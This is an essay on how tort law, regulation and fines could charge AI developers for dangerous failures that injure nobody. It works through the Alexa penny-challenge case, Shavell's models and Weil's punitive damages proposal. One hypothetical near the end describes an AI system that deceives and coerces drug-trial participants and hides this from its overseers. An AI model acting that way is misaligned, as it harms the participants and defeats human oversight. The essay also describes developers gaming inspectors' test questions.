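# Pricing AI failures that cause no injury under tort and regulatory law

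## Why harmless AI failures usually cost developers nothing

An AI near miss is an event in which an AI system behaves dangerously but injures nobody. The most general way to make a company pay for dangerous behaviour is tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. Tort is a form of harm-based liability, in which the duty to pay arises only after someone has suffered a loss that courts recognise. A developer whose system endangers people without hurting them therefore usually pays nothing, however bad the fault. Some statutes do make companies pay for the danger itself, but their coverage is patchy.

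In December 2021, for example, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a "challenge to do". She and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, had been doing a physical education teacher's exercises from YouTube because the weather was bad, and she wanted another. Through an Echo smart speaker, Alexa told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and "touch a penny to the exposed prongs". The stunt had circulated on TikTok for about a year, and NBC DFW noted reports of people losing fingers and hands doing it. Alexa had taken it from a local news website, though it was unclear how the site had described it. Livdahl was in the room, and her daughter was unharmed. Livdahl posted a screenshot on Twitter, and within days Amazon announced that it had fixed the error, without at first explaining how.

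Suppose the family had gone to a lawyer. The two obvious claims are negligence and product liability.

### Negligence and product liability

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi breaks a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The plaintiff must show that each is more likely than not.

The family would have little trouble establishing duty. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts now treat duty as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, with or without a contract. The company could easily foresee danger to a child in the house where the speaker is kept.

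Breach means a failure to take reasonable care, and here it would be open to dispute. The family would say that a careful company does not let a household speaker read out stunts from the web without checking whether they can kill. Amazon could answer that nobody can vet the whole web. A jury would normally decide, with little settled practice to go on, since Choi reports that long-standing efforts to define "reasonable" software development have ended in disagreement between factions.

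Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. If the girl had burned her hand, both would have been fairly easy to argue, because a child who asks for a challenge can be expected to try the one she gets. Choi also doubts that a developer could escape liability by blaming its model's unpredictability, since releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself the developer's act.

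The claim fails because nobody was injured. "Risky conduct alone is not actionable," Choi writes, giving the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a traffic ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence. The family might plead fright instead, but distress without a physical impact or physical symptoms is often not enough, although courts have relaxed that limit somewhat. The facts would not have helped either, since Livdahl described the aftermath as "another good conversation" about not trusting the internet or Alexa.

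Product liability looks more promising, because it sometimes allows a claim against a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution. The plaintiff must show a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. A design defect is in the blueprint, and most American courts look for one by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness. A failure to warn leaves users unaware of a danger that is not obvious. Alexa's reply best fits the description of a design defect, because the speaker was working as Amazon had built it to when it found a challenge on the web and read it out.

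Whether an AI system is a "product" remains unsettled. There is little case law, and van der Merwe and colleagues think the most common answer for software is no, unless it forms part of a physical object. The Echo is a physical object, so the family could have argued that it was a product. Their claim would still have failed, because liability arises only once a product has reached the market and harmed someone, typically through bodily injury or property damage. Under strict liability, the family would not have had to prove carelessness, but they would still have had to prove harm.

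### When the only loss is money

The family had, however, paid for a speaker that was less safe than they supposed. The economic loss rule bars most tort claims of this kind. Under this rule, a person who has lost only money, with no bodily injury or damage to other property, generally cannot recover in tort and has to rely on a contract or warranty. According to Choi, courts reason that purely financial losses are diffuse and hard to measure, which could lead to unlimited liability, and that the parties to a sale can agree in advance who will bear them. A minority of courts allow recovery where they can confine the loss, and claims over professional malpractice and data breaches are sometimes allowed to proceed.

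In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc* (1986), one of the leading American cases on the rule, companies that had chartered four oil supertankers with faulty turbines sought more than $8 million for repairs and lost income. One of the ships, the *Stuyvesant*, had lost its normal power during a severe storm in the Gulf of Alaska but still completed its voyage. Justice Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected the claims. The Court held that when a commercial product damages only itself, the business using it has no product liability claim in maritime law and its complaint belongs under warranty. The charterers had already dropped their warranty claims after the turbine maker objected that the time limit had passed. In the court below, Judge Becker would have let the *Stuyvesant* claim go ahead as a "near miss", because a ship without full power in a storm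 had faced an unreasonable risk even though no calamity followed. The Supreme Court's holding rules out that view in maritime disputes between businesses.

Buyers whose product has never misbehaved are worse placed still. After Firestone tyres began failing on Ford Explorers in the late 1990s, owners whose tyres had performed properly sued over the risk of failure and the lower resale value of their cars. Judge Easterbrook (2002), in *In the Matter of Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc., Tires Products Liability Litigation*, refused to let them proceed as a nationwide class and set out the objection with some arithmetic. A company sells 1,000 widgets at $10,000 each. One per cent of them fail, and each failure causes a loss of $50,000. Ten injured buyers then collect

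10 × $50,000 = $500,000,

which is the whole of the harm. Now let the other 990 buyers sue as well, on the theory that they would have paid $500 less had they known of the risk. They collect

990 × $500 = $495,000,

and the manufacturer pays $995,000 for a defect that did $500,000 of damage. Easterbrook concluded that this would overcompensate buyers as a group and push manufacturers to spend too much on precautions.

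The example also shows how little an uninjured buyer stands to gain when a court allows a claim for breach of warranty or consumer fraud. Such a claim covers the difference in value between the product as promised and the product as delivered, which here is 5 per cent of the price. For a $50 speaker, the same percentage would be $2.50. Many AI services are free, so their users would recover nothing under this measure.

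Scheuerman (2012), in *Against Liability for Private Risk‐Exposure*, calls American courts "intractably divided" over suits about defects that have not yet shown themselves. Easterbrook's summary of the law, "No injury, no tort", overstates their agreement, though he could cite decisions applying the law of some ten states against buyers who brought such suits.

### Near misses, incidents and hazards

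The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has published definitions that help to place these events. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an "AI incident" as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count:

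- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An "AI hazard" has almost the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms.

Perset and Aranda expressly class near misses as hazards. Hazards also include flaws in a system's design, training or setting that have not yet produced any event. Alexa's reading out of unchecked web pages was a hazard before the girl asked her question. The answer she got was a near miss, and it would have been an incident if she had burned her hand. An incident that does limited harm but could easily have done far more is a warning shot. The law treats a warning shot quite differently from a near miss because it gives somebody a claim.

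The OECD also defines harm more broadly than tort courts do. The OECD's *Amazon Alexa Makes Inappropriate Comments to Child, Prompting Parental Outrage* (2026) describes a case in Texas in which Alexa made sexually inappropriate remarks to a four-year-old girl, causing distress, and her mother removed every Alexa device from the home. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, so an event like this can qualify as an incident. A negligence claim for the distress alone would be hard to win, so some failures that hurt people cost developers as little as near misses do.

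Nobody knows how many near misses there are. The OECD takes the entries in its public database of AI incidents from news coverage, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that they are probably only a subset of what happens. A harmless AI failure that gets no news coverage will not appear in the database.

### Luck and who pays

Suppose two companies sell speakers with the same fault, and each speaker gives a child the penny instruction once. A company owes nothing if the child's mother is in the room, but it may owe millions for severe burns or a death if the child is alone and tries it. Gizmodo observed that the girl in the real event could have been seriously harmed if she had not known better or if her mother had not been there. Amazon did not control what the girl knew or whether her mother was present.

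By contrast, a death in the same month led to a lawsuit. *US appeals court takes aim at big tech liability shield* (2024) reports that Nylah Anderson, also ten, died near Philadelphia three weeks before Christmas 2021 after copying a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended the video to her. Her mother sued for negligence and strict product liability. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Judge Shwartz (2024), writing for the appeals court in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, revived it, ruling that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

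The two cases differ in more than their outcome. Nylah had not searched for the video, whereas Livdahl's daughter asked for a challenge, and the appeals court left open whether Section 230 protects the results of a user's search. Anderson also alleged that TikTok knew of the challenge and kept recommending it to children. An injured Alexa user might therefore have lost, but she would have had a case to argue, and juries sometimes side with such plaintiffs. PYMNTS reports that in 2026 a jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded damages in a suit over harm to a young user, though both companies are contesting the verdict.

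Philosophers, following Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel, call this pattern moral luck. People attract more or less blame for the same conduct depending on results they did not control. Zipursky, in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, points to a parallel in criminal law, which has historically punished murderers more heavily than would-be murderers whose shots miss. The parallel is imperfect because a gunman who misses still faces punishment for the attempt, while a careless driver who hits nobody pays no damages.

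Critics such as Christopher Schroeder and Jeremy Waldron have condemned tort law as morally arbitrary for this reason. In *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2007) reply that tort law exists to let wronged people seek redress, so liability naturally depends on whether careless conduct happens to cause damage. That is a good reason not to award Livdahl damages, but it leaves open whether a public authority should charge Amazon for the risk, because a fine is not meant to redress a wrong and doesn't require a victim.

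### The case for waiting for an injury, and the case against

Judges have practical reasons to insist on an injury. After a near miss, it is hard to say who should sue: the girl, every Echo owner, or every child who might have asked for a challenge that weekend. The court would then have to estimate the harm that did not happen by guessing how likely a ten-year-old was to obey and how badly she would have been hurt. There would also be no natural limit on the number of claims. The proposed Firestone classes covered more than 60 million tyres and 3 million vehicles, and Easterbrook thought that suits on such a scale force settlements that reflect fear of a catastrophic verdict as much as the merits. American federal courts also have a standing rule that requires a concrete injury before they will hear a case.

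There is also an economic defence of charging nothing for harmless failures. A company that sells millions of speakers runs the same risk so many times that luck evens out. If it pays in full whenever a child is burned, its payments over the years match the harm its speakers do, so it already has reason to repair the fault before another child is burned. Charging it for each near miss as well would make it pay twice, as the widget example shows.

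As Easterbrook acknowledged, that defence works only if tort law fully compensates the people who are physically injured. If only four of his ten injured buyers sue and win, the manufacturer pays $200,000 for $500,000 of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give several reasons to expect such shortfalls with AI. A woman whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief. Cases can take years or decades to reach judgment. A court cannot collect more than a company owns, so the threat of damages gives the company too little reason to guard against a disaster that would cost more than it is worth. Luck does not even out for a developer that has a few near misses and then one catastrophe. It could have paid for the risk it was running only when the near misses happened, whatever the right amount would be.

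Harm-based liability also reveals little about near misses. Sharkey values product liability partly because lawsuits, and the fear of them, reveal facts about new risks, but a near miss produces no lawsuit. Amazon described its response as "swift action", and no plaintiff could demand the engineering records that would show what the company did.

The rule is tolerable for a household speaker because injuries from bad advice are small enough for Amazon to pay for. It is much harder to defend for systems whose worst failures would be rare and enormous.

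### Ways to charge for danger without an injury

Act-based sanctions punish dangerous conduct or a dangerous product whether or not harm follows. They can have considerable reach where a legislature has provided for them. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to end a suit over alleged breaches of federal privacy statutes, according to PBS's *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy* (2026). Because the government's case rested on the breaches, the government did not have to find a family with a loss like the Andersons'.

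Several legal tools can put some price on danger, though some still depend partly on injury. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter, and some plaintiffs have tried to go further and claim for risk alone. Statutory damages are a sum set by statute for each violation, owed without proof of the amount lost. Product safety regulators can seek fines from a company that learns of a dangerous product and reports it late. A recall requires a manufacturer to remedy a safety defect in products already sold or in use, sometimes through a software update. California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report certain serious events to the authorities. Safe harbours, which aviation has used for decades, spare people who report promptly from punishment or reduce it.

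These tools differ on four points: what triggers the charge, who learns of the failure, how much the developer pays, and whether the fault gets fixed. In the Alexa case, no one was injured, so there was no trigger for a tort claim and Amazon stood to pay nothing in tort. The public learned of the failure because a mother posted a screenshot. Amazon said it had made a repair, but outsiders could only guess what exactly it had repaired.

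## How much a near miss should cost

A company should be charged for near misses only if it would not pay in full for the injuries it causes, and the size of the charge should depend on the shortfall. Amazon stood to pay nothing in tort for the penny answer, which was too little only if it would not have paid in full had a child been hurt.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has worked on this problem since the early 1980s. He assumes that people weigh what they gain from an act against what they expect to pay for it. The law should therefore make what they expect to pay equal to the expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 loss is an expected harm of $100.

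*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies legal methods by the type of sanction, when the law intervenes, and who initiates the intervention. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) describes three points at which the law can intervene. The state can prevent an act, for example by refusing to let a nuclear plant operate. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers even if there is no fire. Charging for a near miss is this second kind of intervention. Or the law can act only after harm occurs, as tort law does.

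### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

The state's limited knowledge of a risk is mostly a reason to wait for harm before imposing a penalty. Suppose the authorities do not know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire. They cannot set a sensible fine for leaving one exposed, but they can make the owner pay when somebody is electrocuted, because the injury is evidence of danger. The case for penalties before harm is stronger when the state knows more than the people taking the risk, as it might about an insecticide that causes cancer. AI developers have the logs and test results,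 so they usually know more about their systems than any agency does. On this factor alone, ordinary liability seems to suit them.

The second factor has the opposite effect. Some people and companies are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is not worth its risk. If the law imposes liability only after harm occurs, it deters only people with assets of at least 500, since a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If a penalty of 100 is certain to follow the act itself, it deters anyone with assets of at least 50. The gap between these thresholds widens as the harm becomes less likely, so it matters for AI failures that are unlikely but enormous.

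Injurers can also avoid being sued, for example when the victim of a bank theft never learns that an AI system helped the thief. Shavell's own examples of hard-to-trace harms are food poisoning and cancers caused by a nuclear leak.

Administrative cost favours liability again, because most dangerous behaviour hurts nobody. Shavell thinks that a system which judged all of it would face at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives the example of a $2,000 sprinkler system that cuts a restaurant's long-term risk of fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers reduce expected harm by $3,000. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500. An inspector spends that on every restaurant, but a court checks only after a fire, which happens to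 1 per cent of restaurants with sprinklers, so its expected cost is $5 for each. Random inspections cost less than universal ones, but Shavell finds that the negligence rule still costs less to enforce. The example assumes, however, that the restaurant can pay and that someone sues.

When those assumptions fail, the two methods usually work best together. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumes that firms differ in how much harm they could do, but that the regulator cannot tell them apart. It therefore sets one safety standard for all, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability leads some of the dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability. Liability alone is best if firms can always pay and are certain to be sued, but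 it adds nothing to regulation if they have too few assets or face too small a chance of suit.

Shavell broadly concludes that the law should leave everyday accidents mainly to liability and directly constrain serious hazards to health or the environment. He argues from a theoretical model and calls much of his discussion of actual legal systems "frankly conjectural", but the argument still gives a usable test for AI. A household speaker made by Amazon resembles an everyday accident risk on most of the four factors, unlike a small company whose AI model could help someone cause a disaster.

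### Attempted crimes

Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, uses deterrence to explain why the law punishes failed crimes. If the law punished a gunman only for the shots that hit, his expected punishment might be smaller than what he hoped to gain. Punishing him for the misses as well raises the expected punishment.

The right sanction for an attempt depends on what the court knows. A court with full information about the act can work out its potential harm and impose the same sanction whether or not that harm occurred. A court with less information should do the same, but it has to find out how likely the attempt was to succeed. Under this reasoning, two companies whose speakers give the same penny instruction to two children would pay the same amount, even if only one child was burned.

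The parallel with crime has limits. An attempt normally requires intent, whereas a developer whose chatbot gives bad advice has at worst been careless. Shavell justifies punishing attempts partly on the grounds that criminals often have little money and are hard to catch, which is not true of Amazon. He also notes that the law does not punish acts whose expected harm is small, such as carrying a concealed pocket knife. A sensible scheme for AI would likewise exempt most wrong answers and charge only for those with a real chance of causing serious harm.

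### Deriving the charge

Suppose that each time a system behaves dangerously, there is a probability q that it causes a harm of size H. The expected harm is qH. If the developer pays

charge = qH

every time, whatever the outcome, and owes nothing further when someone is hurt, it bears the whole expected cost of the behaviour. It will then prevent the behaviour whenever prevention costs less than qH, and nobody has to tell it how.

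Regulators will not see every near miss. If they detect only a share d of them, the developer expects to pay only that share of any charge, so the charge must rise to compensate:

charge = qH/d.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derive the same rule for several types of harmful act. The best fine for an act is its harm divided by the chance of detection, up to the most the offender can pay. If the formula calls for more than that, the law deters too little. When inspectors can find only a very small share of near misses, the formula produces fines that only a rich company could pay, which brings back the judgment-proof problem that act-based charges were meant to solve.

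So far the developer has owed nothing in tort. In practice it is also liable when someone is hurt, up to the value of its assets, A. If A is smaller than H and every victim sues, the developer expects to pay qA in damages for each dangerous act. The near-miss charge should then cover only the remainder:

charge = qH − qA = q(H − A).

Expected damages and the charge add up to qH. If the authorities charged the full qH on top of liability, the developer would expect to pay qH + qA, which is qA too much. For a company that can pay in full, liability already comes to qH, so the extra charge would make it pay twice, as in Judge Easterbrook's widget example.

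Under the shortfall formula, the right charge for a near miss is zero when a company can pay for any harm and is certain to be sued for it. The case for charging a company that can pay in full therefore has to rest on the injuries for which nobody sues. In Shavell's 1983 model, a company expects to pay the smaller of the harm and its assets, multiplied by the chance of a suit, s. The charge then becomes q(H − sA) for a company that cannot pay in full and q(1 − s)H for one that can. If the authorities miss some of the events, they divide the charge by d.

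Strictly, a charge that falls only on harmless events should be slightly higher, because the developer does not pay it when someone is hurt. Dividing the charge by 1 − q corrects for this, though the difference is negligible for rare harms. The formulas do not specify who collects the money. A regulator could take it as a fine, or courts could award it as punitive damages, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes.

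### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives 2,000 answers a year that present a lethal dose of a medicine as safe. Most people who receive one notice the mistake, check the packet or never take the medicine, so each answer has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a death. Each death is valued at $13 million, close to the figure US government agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules against the lives saved.

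The expected harm of one answer is

$13,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = $260,

and for the year it is

2,000 × $260 = $520,000.

If regulators find one answer in ten, the charge for each answer they find rises to $2,600. They find 200 a year, so the total is again $520,000.

At this rate the chatbot would cause one death every 25 years on average. A developer that waited for a death before acting could leave the fault in place for decades, and its managers would probably have moved on before anyone sued. With the charge, it pays every year. A filter that stopped all the lethal answers would be worth installing at $300,000 a year, but not at $800,000. Some people will dislike a rule that lets a company leave a lethal fault unrepaired because the repair costs too much, but any rule that compares costs with risks allows this if the repair is expensive enough.

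The amount also depends on what tort law would collect. The table assumes that regulators detect every answer.

| The developer's position | Expected damages per answer | Near-miss charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never liable | $0 | $260 | $260 |
| Has $3 million and is always sued | $60 | $200 | $260 |
| Can pay in full and is sued for four deaths in ten | $104 | $156 | $260 |
| Can pay in full and is always sued | $260 | $0 | $260 |

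Administrative costs can change these calculations. If it cost $500 to establish that an answer was dangerous, examining all 2,000 would cost $1 million a year, nearly twice the harm at stake. Detecting one in ten and charging ten times as much would be cheaper, but regulators would still have to search through many harmless answers to find the 200. Kaplow and Shavell show that when detection costs money, the best expected fine can be somewhat below the harm, because deterring the last few offenders costs more than it saves.

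### What a developer that reports should pay

A near miss leaves no victim to sue and bring out the facts, so the developer is the cheapest source of information about it. Shavell suggests larger rewards for whistle-blowers, since people inside organisations often know about violations. The developer could also report itself, but it won't if reporting costs more than keeping quiet.

Kaplow and Shavell worked out how much a company that comes forward should pay. In their basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act and then whether to admit it. Those who say nothing are examined with probability p and pay a sanction s if caught, so they expect to pay ps. Those who admit the act pay a fixed amount r and escape examination. They will admit it as long as r is no higher than ps. If the authority sets r equal to ps, people expect to pay the same for the act as before, so deterrence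 does not change. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess.

In the dosage example, a developer that does not report an answer has a one-in-ten chance of paying $2,600 for it, an expected cost of $260. A developer that reports the answer should therefore pay $260, or slightly less to encourage reporting. This is a tenth of the penalty for an unreported answer that regulators find, but it still covers the full expected harm. The reporting developer avoids only the multiplier, which makes up for the near misses that regulators do not find.

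Forgiving the whole charge would go too far if the aim is to price the risk. A company that owed nothing for a reported near miss could let its chatbot keep giving potentially lethal answers indefinitely, as long as it reported them. Many existing safe harbours do waive the whole charge for those who report, so they have to rely on something else to get faults fixed.

The model also requires regulators to keep checking companies that report nothing, since a silent company faces the $260 only because it might be caught. If every guilty company reports, any company that inspectors penalise for concealment is an innocent one they have misjudged. Such mistakes are a real risk with chatbots, because experts could disagree about whether a particular answer was dangerous.

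Reports also cost money to process. Kaplow and Shavell calculate that self-reporting saves money only if the examinations it avoids cost more than collecting the extra payments it creates. With a one-in-ten chance of examination, an examination has to cost more than nine times as much as collecting a payment. An investigation into a serious AI failure may well cost that much, but an investigation into a minor bad answer is less likely to, so a developer might better report thousands of minor bad answers in a single batch.

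Kaplow and Shavell offer several reasons why people stay silent in practice. They think the discount for reporting is often too small. Some people underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or do not know that they have done anything wrong. Others know that they are unlikely to be caught. Ignorance is a particular problem with chatbots, because a developer has to search its logs before it can report anything. If reporting and silence cost the same, the developer gains nothing from the search except the chance to fix the problem, so the discount should be large enough to cover the cost of searching.

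### Estimating the probability

The charge is only as accurate as the estimate of q, and q is rarely known. Before any adjustment for detection, the charge for a lethal dosage answer should be $2,600 if the true chance of death is 1 in 5,000, but $26 if it is 1 in 500,000. A developer charged far too little would not fix the fault, while one charged far too much might stop its chatbot from discussing medicines at all, which would hurt people who need the information.

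Estimating the chance of harm from experience takes many near misses. Suppose the chatbot gave 10,000 lethal answers over five years and nobody died. A statistician could then say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of death was below about 1 in 3,300. That is consistent with a charge of up to $3,900, fifteen times the one in the example. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record from which to estimate the chance, so the regulator would have to rely on tests and expert judgement. Shavell's live-wire example applies fully here, except that waiting for the harm to occur is a poor way to learn about the risk of a disaster.

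One shortcut would be to assume a fixed ratio between near misses and serious accidents. Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed one for industrial accidents in 1931. He wrote that of 330 similar accidents involving the same person, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers later drew the figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the harmless events at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top.

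If such a ratio held for chatbots, a regulator could take q directly from it. Heinrich's critics have objected that his original records are not available to check, that the ratio varies between industries and kinds of accident, and that deaths often have different causes from minor injuries. A factory can prevent hundreds of slips on wet floors without making an explosion any less likely. Heinrich's own figures concerned accidents of the same kind, so they never justified adding up different kinds of events.

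The dispute matters for AI because a developer's most frequent near misses may have little to do with its worst risks. A model's bad dosage answers can help predict deaths from such answers, but they are weak evidence about whether it would help someone make a weapon. A regulator that charged one price for every near miss would push developers to reduce the common failures first, even if the rare ones carried most of the expected harm. The price has to follow qH for each kind of failure, estimated separately.

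### Hiding near misses and misreading them

A developer can also reduce what it pays by making near misses harder to find. The formula qH/d treats the detection rate as fixed, but the developer partly controls it. It could delete logs sooner, or block the exact questions that inspectors use as tests while still answering similar ones. Suppose it reduces detection from one answer in ten to one in fifty while the charge stays at $2,600. Its expected cost per answer falls from $260 to $52, which saves it $416,000 a year without making users any safer. The regulator could raise the charge to match only if it knew that detection had fallen. Any charge of this kind would therefore need to be accompanied by record-keeping duties and penalties for concealment.

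Even an honest company may draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem and survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the success, and more favourably than after the failure.

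In another experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on when a dust storm might wreck it. Those who were told that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on than those who were not. The near misses had made the risk feel smaller, although they had not made the rover any sturdier.

These were hypothetical decisions by individuals, and a company with a good safety team might do better. But they cast doubt on the zero in the last row of the table. A rich developer that is certain to be sued has a strong financial reason to repair a fault before it hurts someone, but its managers have to recognise the fault as a danger. If they take 2,000 lethal answers and no deaths as evidence that users are sensible, they will not make the repair, no matter how large the damages would be.

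## Punitive damages and claims for risk alone

Tort law could charge for risk in two ways. Courts could treat exposure to a danger as an injury, so that people could sue before it harmed them. Or they could wait until a dangerous system does a little harm, then make the developer pay for the far greater harm it risked. American courts have tried the first approach in cases about asbestos and tobacco. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed the second.

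### Paying for exposure

Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for the Metro-North railway in New York, breathed asbestos dust for about an hour each working day over three years. He had no symptoms, but his experts estimated his added risk of dying from an asbestos disease at between 1 and 5 per cent. He brought what lawyers call a medical monitoring claim, asking the railway to pay for extra medical check-ups that would cost about $950 a year.

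In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a railway worker's claim for a lump sum to cover medical monitoring. Justice Breyer noted that tens of millions of people might have had exposures that would justify some monitoring, and worried that their claims would absorb money needed by people who were already ill. The ruling applied only to a federal statute on railway workers, and it left room for a narrower remedy, such as a court-run fund. Justice Ginsburg would have allowed the claim.

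State courts can rule differently, as the highest court in Massachusetts did in *Donovan v. Philip Morris USA* (2009). Long-term Marlboro smokers who did not have lung cancer wanted the company to pay for regular chest scans. The court said they could recover the cost if the company's negligence had exposed them to a hazardous substance, the exposure had caused at least subcellular changes that substantially raised their risk of serious disease, and early testing would make a real difference to their treatment. It left open whether someone with no bodily change could sue. A jury later found for Philip Morris.

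Even when a claim of this kind succeeds, the award covers only the cost of sensible monitoring, which may be much less than the expected harm. If a death is valued at $13 million, as in the dosage example, Buckley's 1 per cent risk was an expected harm of $130,000. Thirty years of check-ups would have cost $28,500.

Most AI near misses would not qualify for medical monitoring anyway. Monitoring makes sense when a danger stays in the body, but the danger from Alexa's penny challenge was over within minutes and left nothing to test for. Someone who took too much paracetamol on a chatbot's advice would come closer to qualifying, because liver damage can take days to show, and they might recover the cost of some blood tests.

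### Replacing a suspect batch

The European Union's Court of Justice went further in *Boston Scientific* (2015). A manufacturer had found that a seal in some of its pacemakers could decay and drain the battery without warning, and it advised doctors to consider replacing them. German health insurers paid for the operations and sued to recover their costs, although nobody had shown that the devices removed were faulty.

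The Court held that if devices from a production series have a potential defect, a court may treat every device in the series as defective, because people whose lives may depend on an implant are entitled to expect a very high level of safety. The cost of surgery to replace the devices counted as damage from personal injury if the surgery was necessary. The case also involved defibrillators with a magnetic switch that could stick. For those, the national court had to decide whether doctors could simply have turned the switch off.

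An AI model is more like the defibrillator. Every copy has the same fault, so nobody would need to argue about batches, but the developer can usually correct or withdraw the model remotely, without surgery. The main expense is likely to be checking what the model has already done. If a hospital used a faulty model to write 20,000 medication summaries, and a pharmacist needs $15 worth of time to check each one, the checks would cost $300,000. Because this loss is purely financial, the ruling gives the hospital little help, and the hospital would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer.

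The ruling also has the awkward side effect of making the pacemaker manufacturer liable because it tested its devices and warned doctors about them. If it had said nothing, patients would have kept their pacemakers, and the insurers would have had no operations to claim for, at least until a battery failed.

### Whether risk wrongs anyone

In *Unrealized Torts* (2002), Goldberg and Zipursky, who see tort law as a means of redress, object to treating risk as an injury. On their view, the duty of care is a duty not to injure people through carelessness. A company that endangers someone without injuring her may have behaved badly, but it has not yet done to her what the duty forbids, so she has no claim against it.

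People who see tort law mainly as a deterrent reply that this misunderstands the plaintiff's role. They think a lawsuit should make whoever creates a risk pay for it, and that the plaintiff is useful because she has a reason to bring the case. If the developer pays damages equal to the expected harm, it will take the right precautions regardless of who receives the money.

The reply explains why the developer should pay, but not why the exposed person should receive the money. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million injury. Paying each of them $10,000 for the risk costs the developer $10 million, which equals the expected harm. Ten of them are then injured, and each has only $10,000 towards a $1 million loss, while the other 990 have a windfall. If the ten can sue again, the developer pays nearly twice, as in Easterbrook's widget example. A fine paid to the state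 avoids this problem, which is a good reason to leave pure risk to regulators.

### Charging the warning shot

Weil's proposal still requires an injured plaintiff but changes the amount of damages. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the judgment-proof problem and adds that the worst disasters would leave no working court in which to sue. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, while *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could feasibly cover most or all of about $20 billion. Once damages exceed what a developer and its insurer can pay, the developer loses no more for killing ten million people than for killing one million.

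He would therefore collect the money earlier, from cases small enough for the developer to pay. Suppose a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from the catastrophe was

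0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer cannot be made to pay for the catastrophe after it happens, but it can be made to pay for having risked it.

The punitive damages are one part of a larger scheme that Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, as the law already does for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. He argues that a plaintiff suing for negligence has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, and that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Developers would have to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible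 would then have to persuade an insurer, which has its own money at stake. Weil also suggests that legislatures could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall to plaintiffs.

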